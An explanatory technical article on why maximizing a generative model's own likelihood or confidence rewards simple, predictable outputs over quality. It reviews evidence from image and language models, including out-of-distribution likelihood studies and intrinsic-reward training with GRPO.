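# Why maximizing a model's own likelihood rewards simplicity over quality

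## What does a model's likelihood measure?

A generative model is a program that has learned a probability distribution from a large collection of examples, usually text or images. Chatbots and image generators produce their output by sampling from such a distribution. Given a finished text or image, the model can also compute how probable it is, which researchers call its likelihood. Computing the likelihood requires no human judge, and researchers have used it to flag unusual inputs, to choose among candidate answers and, more recently, to provide a reward for further training.

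A model's likelihood is a poor guide to quality because plain, repetitive or easily compressed outputs tend to score highest, whether or not they are good.

### Text: probabilities and code lengths

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At every position the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, given the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for the whole text: multiply together the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

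$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives "the" a probability of 1/16 as the opening word, "cat" 1/64 after "the", and "sat" 1/8 after "the cat", then the probability of "the cat sat" is the product, 1/8192. Its log-likelihood in base 2 is the sum of the logarithms, −4 − 6 − 3 = −13. If "sang" has a probability of 1/128 in the last position, "the cat sang" scores −17 and is sixteen times less probable. No term in the sum represents whether cats sing. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that no term in the whole training objective refers to the world.

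The score with its sign flipped is also the approximate number of bits that a compressor built on this model would need to store the text, about 13 for "the cat sat" and about 17 for "the cat sang". *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains the method, called arithmetic coding, using the four letters AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter A has probability 0.45, so it gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that interval in the same way for the second letter, and the letter I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the fourth letter, the coder outputs a binary fraction that identifies the remaining interval, here the seven digits 0101010. A more probable text leaves a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to identify.

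A text has a high likelihood under a model exactly when the model can compress it into a short code. For example, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, not counting the size of the model itself. The common compressor gzip reduced it to 32.3%.

### Images: densities and bits per dimension

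Many image models treat pixel values as continuous numbers. Any one exact image then has probability zero, so the model assigns it a density, which is probability per unit of volume. A density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive. The density also depends on the units. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 raises the base-2 log-density of every image by about eight bits per pixel value. Log-densities are therefore comparable only when the pixel values are on the same scale.

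Image files also cause a problem because they store whole numbers. A continuous model can place ever narrower spikes on the 256 permitted values and reach an arbitrarily high likelihood without learning anything about images. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) describe the usual remedy, dequantization, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel value before scoring. They prove that the average log-density of the noisy images is then no higher than the log-likelihood of a proper discrete model on the original images. The negative of that average is again a code length, or at least an upper bound on one.

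To compare images of different sizes, researchers divide by the number $D$ of pixel values and report bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per dimension. In *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) reached 2.50 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the average code length falls from 24,576 bits to 7,680. Small differences per dimension add up over a whole image. If one CIFAR-10 image scores 0.01 lower than another, its code is about 31 bits shorter, and the model assigns it roughly two billion times the probability. Shen and colleagues note that likelihood is sensitive to fine detail and exact pixel values, whereas the common measures of image quality emphasize coarse patterns and overall consistency.

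### Denoising error as a stand-in

Many current image generators are diffusion or flow-matching models. During training, the developer mixes a real image with random noise, and the network learns to work out what noise was added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a few dozen steps. Such a model defines a probability density, and *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) gives the formula for it. Computing the density involves following the image along a differential equation to pure noise and adding up a quantity called the divergence along the way. The divergence contains one derivative for every pixel value, so large images require a lot of computation.

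The network's own error offers a cheaper route. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, start from the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. For a diffusion model it takes the form

$$-\mathrm{ELBO}(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert\hat\epsilon(z_\lambda)-\epsilon\rVert^2\,d\lambda+c$$

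where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\hat\epsilon$ the network's estimate of it, $z_\lambda$ the noisy image, $\lambda$ the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and $c$ a constant that does not depend on the network. Small errors across the noise levels mean a high lower bound. Kingma and Gao show that the popular training losses, flow matching included, differ from this expression only in how heavily they weight each noise level.

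Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, turned the error into a score for a model's own pictures, here called denoising self-confidence. They take a picture that the model has just generated, in the compressed "latent" form $z_0$ on which the network operates, and mix it with fresh noise: $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$. The network estimates the noise, and they average the squared error over eight noise draws to get $\mathrm{MSE}_t$. The score is the average over several noise levels of

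$$S_t=-\log(\mathrm{MSE}_t+\delta)$$

with $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. This remains a stand-in for log-likelihood. It checks a handful of noise levels, weights them equally and takes the logarithm before averaging, so the guarantee behind the ELBO no longer covers it. The two scores do share a direction, since both rise when the network recovers the noise more accurately.

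### The family of confidence scores

Language models give exact token probabilities, and researchers have built several scores from them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. In these scores, $p_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$ of an output of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and $V$ is the vocabulary size.

| Score | Formula | Depends on |
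|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | the sampled tokens |
| Mean token log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | the sampled tokens |
| Negative token entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ | the whole distribution |
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_t\sum_v \log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$ | the whole distribution |

Sequence probability is the likelihood itself. It cannot rise as a text grows, because no token has a probability above 1. The mean token log-probability removes this automatic penalty on length. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this mean "trajectory-level entropy", although for a single output it is the log-likelihood per token.

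Self-certainty comes from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), where it served to pick the best of several sampled answers. It is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, to the model's prediction. The KL divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ lies from a distribution $P$:

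$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero somewhere that $P$ does not.

A vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, is enough to show how the scores differ. Each row below shows one possible prediction for a single position. All logarithms are natural.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Log-probability if A comes up | Log-probability if B comes up | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
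|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.36 | −2.30 | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.36 | −1.27 | −0.70 | 1.32 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −0.71 | 2.42 |

If the model samples A, the top two predictions give it the same likelihood, yet self-certainty triples from one to the other because the second prediction all but excludes C and D. Within the top row, sampling B in place of A lowers the log-probability from −0.36 to −2.30 and leaves self-certainty at 0.43. (In a longer text the choice still matters indirectly, since the sampled token becomes context for later predictions.)

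The prediction in the bottom row is close to a coin toss between A and B, yet it has the highest self-certainty of the three. The formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so tokens with probabilities near zero dominate the result, and nearly all tokens in a real vocabulary are that improbable. Lowering entropy and raising self-certainty are functionally similar, as He et al. describe them, but only loosely. The last two predictions have almost the same entropy, but their self-certainty differs by a factor of nearly two.

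### Likelihood on data and likelihood on one's own samples

Developers normally build a language model by maximum likelihood. They adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make the average log-likelihood of the training examples as high as possible. Self-likelihood is the log-likelihood that a model assigns to an output it generated itself, and maximizing it looks nearly identical on paper:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]\qquad\text{against}\qquad\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

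The two objectives differ only in the source of $x$, but they can rank models in opposite order. Suppose a dataset contains two pictures, one plain and one detailed, that appear equally often. A uniform model gives each a probability of 0.5, while a skewed model gives the plain picture 0.99 and the detailed one 0.01. On the data, the uniform model has an average log-likelihood of −1 bit and the skewed model −3.3 bits, because half of the data is the detailed picture, which the skewed model considers very unlikely. On their own samples, the uniform model still averages −1 bit, but the skewed model averages −0.08 bits because only 1% of its samples are the detailed picture.

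Maximum likelihood ties a model to real data. Aboulalaâ shows that it amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the model, which becomes very large when the model assigns near-zero probability to real examples. A model that ignores detail therefore scores worse on each detailed example in the data. The average log-likelihood a model assigns to its own outputs, by contrast, is the negative entropy of its distribution. This quantity doesn't depend on real examples, and it is highest when the model always produces the same output.

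Even a model's likelihood on real data is a poor measure of how good its samples are. Theis and colleagues imagine mixing an excellent image model with a source of pure static, so that 99% of samples are static. The log-likelihood of any given image drops by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, while different models' log-likelihoods on CIFAR-10 images can differ by thousands. Maximum likelihood does force a model to cover the data, but training on the model's own likelihood removes that requirement.

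### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model on its own outputs. The model, called the policy, generates an output for a prompt, a reward function scores the output, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The reward usually comes from outside the model, such as from a program that checks mathematical answers or a second model trained on human preferences. An intrinsic reward comes from the model itself. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) replaces the answer checker with the model's self-certainty, and Kim and Cho reward an image generator with its denoising self-confidence.

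Nothing in the reward itself keeps the policy close to its starting point, so developers often add a KL penalty. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. Under an intrinsic reward this term is the main remaining link to real data, because the reference model learned from real examples. The link is often weak or absent. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005 in their mathematics runs and Kim and Cho to 0.04, values that are hard to compare because the rewards differ. Jin and colleagues train with no penalty, and so does *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematical reasoning that drops the term to encourage exploration.

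Most of the work on intrinsic rewards described here runs on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, often 16, and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

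Outputs with a positive advantage $\hat A_i$ become more probable and the others become less probable, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so four outputs with self-certainty scores of 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 receive the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as four outputs with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

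Flow-GRPO, the version for image generators, adds randomness to an otherwise deterministic sampling procedure, so that each denoising step has a probability the algorithm can raise or lower. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives groups whose scores barely differ less effect on the update. The code still subtracts the mean of each prompt's own group, which removes the effect of a hard prompt that lowers every picture's score equally. But if one picture of a cat has a bare wall behind it and another has a crowded bookshelf, any difference in score that the backgrounds cause still affects the update.

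## Do models give simpler data a higher likelihood?

Researchers noticed the bias while looking for a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign one of those labels to any picture, even one of a house number. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a generative model trained on the same data is not a reliable safeguard, because inputs unlike the training data do not always get the low likelihood that researchers expected.

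### House numbers and photographs

The best-known test in "Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" compared CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of subjects such as dogs, trucks and horses, with SVHN, a set of equally small colour images of house numbers. The model was Glow, which gives an exact density by turning an image into Gaussian noise through reversible steps. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for SVHN. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the average code was therefore about 3,300 bits shorter for a house number than for a new CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images could not account for the gap.

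Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, needed 2.96 bits per dimension for new clothing pictures and 1.83 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than their own data. Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result with two other kinds of model. They used PixelCNN, which predicts pixel values one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

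When the datasets were swapped, Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images, so the models were not just favouring data they were not trained on. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all. Under the model trained on CIFAR-10, one such image took 0.589 bits per dimension.

Generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, show a similar pattern. They do not normally provide a likelihood, but *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) used densities extracted from them and found that the most likely images tend to show small objects on large, simple backgrounds. The most likely images were also of high quality and the least likely of low quality, so a preference for simplicity does not always work against quality.

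### Twelve datasets and three compressors

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that complexity was the common factor. They resized images from 12 datasets to the CIFAR-10 format and scored them with Glow and with PixelCNN++, a refined version of PixelCNN. The averages below come from a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10.

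| Dataset | Content | Average log-likelihood per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | a single flat colour | −0.25 |
| Omniglot | handwritten characters | −0.43 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | −0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | greyscale clothing | −0.83 |
| SVHN | house numbers | −1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (new images) | animals and vehicles | −2.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | objects of 100 kinds | −2.27 |
| CelebA | faces | −2.42 |
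| FaceScrub | faces | −2.43 |
| TinyImageNet | objects of 200 kinds | −2.51 |
| TrafficSign | traffic signs | −2.51 |
| Noise | random pixel values | −8.22 |

Serrà and colleagues based their measure of image complexity on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given image. No algorithm can compute it, but the size of a losslessly compressed file gives an upper bound. They compressed the images with PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF, and all three gave similar results. Across all the datasets together, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for the models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for those trained on FashionMNIST. A correlation of −1 would mean that log-likelihood falls in an exact straight line as compressed size grows.

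They also varied complexity directly. Starting with pictures of random noise, they replaced each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average colour, then did the same with blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, the largest of which covers the whole picture and leaves a single colour. The log-likelihood rose as the blocks grew, even though none of these pictures resembled anything in CIFAR-10. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of complexity, because averaging also pulls the colours towards mid-grey, and Nalisnick and colleagues had found that greying an image is enough to raise its likelihood.

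Likelihood depends on more than file size, however. PixelCNN++ gave a traffic sign a lower likelihood than a CIFAR-10 training image in about 60% of random pairs, although the sign had the larger PNG file in only 36% of them. For CelebA faces, the figures were 62% and 41%. Unfamiliar content lowers an image's likelihood somewhat, but for house numbers the advantage of being simple was large enough to outweigh this effect.

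### Between datasets and within a dataset

All of these comparisons mix two claims. The first is that a simple dataset scores higher on average than a complex one, and the second is that, among images of the same kind, the simpler ones score higher. A strong correlation across pooled datasets supports the first claim but may be no evidence for the second. Suppose one dataset has two images that compress to 1 and 2 kilobytes, both with a log-likelihood of −1, and another has two images that compress to 5 and 6 kilobytes, both with a log-likelihood of −3. The correlation between file size and log-likelihood over all four images is −0.97, yet within each dataset file size makes no difference to the likelihood. Flat colours and pure noise, at the two ends of the table above, inflate a pooled correlation in the same way.

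The second claim matters more for rewards because GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt. It would compare a plain picture of a dog with a cluttered one, but not with a picture of a house number.

Some direct evidence suggests that models give simpler images within a dataset a higher likelihood. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) plotted the log-probabilities of 50,000 ImageNet test images and found a second peak at the high end, made up of greyscale photographs. When a greyscale picture is stored as colour, each pixel's three colour values are identical, which makes the picture simpler but doesn't improve its quality. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) likewise reports a strong correlation between a diffusion model's log-likelihood for an image and the size of the image's PNG file.

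### Ranking the same images with different networks

The broadest study of such rankings is *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, by Lu, Hao and Chen (2026). They separate the trained network from the method of getting a density out of it, which lets them include networks not built to produce a likelihood. They introduce two kinds of estimator.

Autoregressive self-estimators suit models that predict an image piece by piece, such as PixelCNN++ and iGPT, a transformer that treats an image as a sequence of pixels. The model assigns a probability to each piece, and the estimator adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, as it does for text.

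Jacobian-based estimators suit networks that turn an image $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$. They build on the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|$$

Here $p_z$ is the density of the features, often close to a Gaussian, and $J_f$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel. The determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around the image. If the network doubles distances along a line, a short segment of the line maps to a segment twice as long in feature space, which holds about twice as much probability, so the density at $x$ doubles. The formula is exact for Glow. I-JEPA and DINOv2 learn features for recognizing images rather than generating them. Their features only roughly follow a Gaussian, and the estimator relies on the stretching term, so it gives a density score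 rather than a true likelihood.

Lu and colleagues then ranked CIFAR-10 images by density and compared that order with the images' complexity as measured by JPEG. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the items and equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation between high density and low complexity was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model, 0.73 for iGPT and 0.58 for I-JEPA. Squaring these figures shows that one ranking accounts for 81% of the variation in the other for PixelCNN++, but only 34% for I-JEPA. Still, all four networks tended to give simpler images higher density within a single dataset, despite their different designs and training objectives.

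They found the same tendency in larger pictures. On ImageNet photographs of eagles, the rankings from the diffusion model, I-JEPA and DINOv2 correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66. Clean, simple pictures ranked toward the high-density end, and cluttered, heavily textured ones toward the low-density end. Every picture shows an eagle, so differences in subject can't explain the order.

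### Training only on complex images

Lu and colleagues tested whether the models rank simple images highly because such images are common in the training data. They sorted the training images by density and trained new models on only the 10% with the lowest density, which are the most complex. The new models still gave their highest densities to simple images, although their training data contained none of that kind. Two saved versions of the new PixelCNN++ ranked images almost as the original had, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.98.

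The next experiment used only one training image, a complex one with the lowest density of all. Glow still ranked unseen CIFAR-10 images in almost the same order as when it was trained on the full dataset. The ranking also held for iGPT, but not for PixelCNN++, where the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.13 in both saved versions. PixelCNN++ instead gave high density to images that looked superficially like its training image. Lu and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to that image's colours and textures.

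Untrained networks show how much of the ranking comes from the architecture alone. iGPT and PixelCNN++ with random initial parameters produced rankings that had almost no correlation with their rankings after training (0.03 and 0.02). These two networks acquire the ranking in training, even though the particular training images hardly affect it. An untrained Glow's ranking already correlated at 0.48 with that of the fully trained version, and at 0.70 and 0.75 with those of the versions trained on one image. So part of what looks like learning from a single image comes from Glow's architecture, which makes the Glow result less surprising, but the iGPT result can't be explained this way.

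Earlier work had found similar results. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the large, general 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Every pair of models ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. For diffusion-type models, *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* found that the estimated log-probabilities do not depend on the specific training images.

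These experiments weaken the usual interpretation of likelihood as a measure of how common similar images were in the training data. The 10% experiment also suggests that developers could not make likelihood favour rich, detailed pictures by training a model only on such pictures, because plain ones would still get a higher likelihood.

### Networks that do not follow the pattern

DINOv2 is the clearest exception among the trained networks. It takes larger images than CIFAR-10 provides, so Lu and colleagues enlarged the images by smooth interpolation before scoring them. DINOv2's ranking of the enlarged images correlated only weakly with most of the other rankings and showed no steady progression from simple to complex. Enlargement alone can't explain this, because I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged images and kept the usual order. Lu and colleagues' working interpretation,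 a plausible guess, is that the result comes from a combination of the enlargement and DINOv2's own tendencies. They point out that DINOv2 behaves like the others on ImageNet.

Schirrmeister and colleagues produced another exception by changing the architecture of Glow. Standard Glow is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the whole image, so each step works on neighbouring pixels. Two standard Glow models, one trained on FashionMNIST and the other on MNIST, ranked images similarly, with a correlation of 0.85. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, in which every pixel can affect every output, the correlation fell to −0.2. The altered network also modelled its data much less well, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9. Not every network therefore learns the shared ranking, although those that model images well mostly have.

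### Rectified flows and comparisons within a class

Much of this evidence comes from older model designs, whereas many current image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use rectified flow, a form of flow matching in which the path from noise to image is a straight line. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) computed likelihoods for CIFAR-10 images that their rectified-flow model had not seen in training. The images with the highest likelihood looked plain and compressed to small files, while those with the lowest likelihood were intricate. For the likelihood itself, they show only examples from the two extremes and report no correlation over the whole set.

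They do give correlations for a reconstruction error, which is closer to the denoising self-confidence that Kim and Cho use as a reward. They mix an image with noise and let the network predict the direction from the noise to the image. Averaging the predictions over several noise draws roughly cancels the noise and leaves an estimate of the image, and the score is the squared distance between the estimate and the original. A simple image should then have a small error. The rank correlations between error and compressed size bear this out:

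| Dataset | Images not used in training | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| SVHN | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The lower figures for training images probably reflect memorization, which Rao and Moyer set out to detect. A network can reconstruct a complex picture well if it has memorized it. A newly generated picture is more like an image the network has not seen, so the left-hand column is more relevant to a reward. In that column, error and complexity are strongly linked in all three datasets.

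*Learning $\omega$-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison within one prompt. It uses a flow model that takes a class label as input to rank the real ImageNet photographs in each of 1,000 classes by their density given the label. It then compares the top and bottom tenths of each class using CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a description. On average, the top tenth scored much further towards "simple" and away from "complex" than the bottom tenth. The highest-ranked photographs of hammerhead sharks, for example, had relatively simple compositions. The two groups hardly differed on a contrast between natural and synthetic pictures.

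The bias towards simplicity almost disappeared when Falkiewicz and colleagues changed the score to give more weight to how much the label raises an image's density. They call the analysis exploratory, and it depends on the wording of the CLIP descriptions. With the changed score, the top-ranked pictures became steadily more complex in some classes and simpler in others, while in other classes the trend reversed partway.

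## Why does simplicity raise likelihood?

Log-likelihood is negative code length, so a plain picture, which takes few bits to store, has a high likelihood. The most basic explanation is that most of a picture's bits encode fine detail that no model could have predicted. Researchers have also attributed the effect to the pixel statistics of the datasets, the design of particular networks, the geometry of the space of images and the scale on which pixel values are recorded. Several of these explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can distinguish between them.

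### The cost of unpredictable detail

Suppose a model predicts each pixel in two 8 × 8 patches of a greyscale photograph from the pixels before it. The first patch shows a painted wall, where each pixel matches its neighbour with probability 1/2 and is one level lighter or one level darker with probability 1/4 each. The negative log-likelihood averages 1.5 bits per pixel, or 96 bits for the patch. The second patch shows gravel, where each pixel is equally likely to have any of 64 grey levels, so the negative log-likelihood is 6 bits per pixel, or 384 bits for the patch. The model already has the exact probabilities for both patches, so further training would not close the gap.

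The subject of a picture takes very few bits to encode by comparison. If photographs showed 1,000 kinds of object equally often, naming the kind would take about 10 bits, while the gravel patch alone takes 288 bits more than the wall. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common kinds, so the kind accounts for 3.3 of the roughly 10,600 bits that Glow needed for a new image. Other facts about the scene, such as where the animal stands and which way it faces, also take bits, but a few dozen facts at several bits each would still be a small part of the total.

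Diffusion models show the same effect through their denoising error. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) argues that faint noise is easier to identify in a simple image. Nearly every speckle on a blank wall must be noise, while a speckle on gravel could be part of a stone. Goodier and Campbell trained a diffusion model on FashionMNIST clothing pictures and found that, at low noise levels, its error was lower on handwritten digits than on new clothing pictures. At higher noise levels, which hide fine detail, the order reversed. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had a lower error on house numbers than on new CIFAR-10 pictures across the noise levels. The choice of noise levels can therefore change how strongly a score such as denoising self-confidence favours simple pictures, but avoiding low levels would not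 remove the bias in every case.

The coding explanation still has a gap. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, support it with Shannon's source coding theorem, which sets the entropy of the source as the lower limit on a lossless code's average length. But the theorem is about images from the source the code was designed for, so it doesn't determine how many bits a model trained on photographs will need for images of house numbers. Simple images from another source will need few bits only if the model's way of predicting pixels also works on them.

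Blank areas raise an image's likelihood because photographs contain skies and walls. Other kinds of simplicity may not. A few lines of code can turn the digits of pi into a grid of grey values, so the grid has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a PNG compressor would treat it as random noise, and an image model almost certainly would too. Images score well when their pixels are predictable from nearby pixels, which is a narrower property than having a short description.

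### Pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation based only on the average and the spread of pixel values. They approximated the log-density around a central image $x_0$ by a quadratic curve. If the training data $p^*$ and some other dataset $q$ both have $x_0$ as their average image, the difference between their expected log-likelihoods is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

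Here $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, $\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)$ is the curvature of the log-density at $x_0$, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the log-density decreases in every direction from $x_0$, the dataset whose points lie closer to $x_0$ has the higher average log-density.

They then applied the formula to constant-volume Glow, a variant that stretches space by the same factor for every image. Here the formula reduces to a sum over the three colour channels, in which lower variance can only raise the likelihood. Summed over all pixel positions, the channel variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's variance is lower in all three channels, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever parameters the network has learned. That would explain why the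 gap persisted throughout training and in an average of five models. The formula also fits the finding that greying an image, which shrinks its variance, raises its likelihood.

However, the greying result fits the coding explanation equally well. Halving the contrast of the gravel patch reduces each pixel's possible grey levels from 64 to 32, which saves one bit per pixel. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to make pixels less predictable while barely changing their variance.

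Lu and colleagues did this by adding very faint Gaussian noise to SVHN. The variance of its pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027. CIFAR-10's variance was still much higher at 0.06262, so by the variance explanation SVHN should have kept its lead. Instead, the likelihoods of the noisy house numbers dropped below those of CIFAR-10. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 grey levels out of 255.)

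The coding explanation predicts a drop of this kind. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 grey levels has an entropy of about 2.7 bits per pixel value, and no model can encode the noisy images in fewer bits than that on average. Clean house numbers took only 2.39 bits per value in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment, so the noise alone takes more bits than the entire clean image did. This calculation doesn't prove that the noisy images must take more than CIFAR-10's 3.46 bits, but it shows how a barely visible change can have such a large effect.

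Lu and colleagues used an ordinary Glow, but the prediction that holds for any parameters covers only the constant-volume variant. Their result therefore doesn't directly contradict the derivation, but it does rule out low variance as a general explanation. Nalisnick and colleagues had themselves called the expansion a crude approximation.

### What flow networks learn

Glow belongs to a family of models called normalizing flows. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined one of their reversible steps, the coupling layer. A mask divides the pixels into two sets, for instance the black and white squares of a checkerboard. The layer leaves the first set, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and uses it to compute a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for the second set:

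$$y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot\exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel value has its own multiplier. The layer adds the sum of the scales to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and large outputs have a low density under the Gaussian. Large scales therefore raise the likelihood only if $-t$ accurately predicts the hidden pixels, so that little remains to magnify. If the typical error falls from ten grey levels to one, the layer can use a multiplier ten times as large, which adds $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, per pixel value to the log-likelihood. A flow therefore gives a high likelihood to images whose pixels are easy to predict, even though it never predicts pixels in sequence.

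In the networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained, the scales were largest on backgrounds and on big patches of a single colour. The networks could also predict hidden pixels in unfamiliar data. RealNVP, an earlier flow, predicted them well in handwritten digits after training only on clothing. In another test, the masks hid the whole top or bottom half of the image, so most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours. The network could still predict them because its first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and its second layer used that information to reconstruct the top, even for digits.

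Maximum likelihood doesn't prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density there is another that assigns the same density to every training image and an arbitrarily high density to any finite set of other images. Both have the same training likelihood, so the network's design and the training procedure determine which one the developer gets. When they explicitly trained flows to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one, the flows separated the two, so the networks can make this distinction even though ordinary training doesn't require it.

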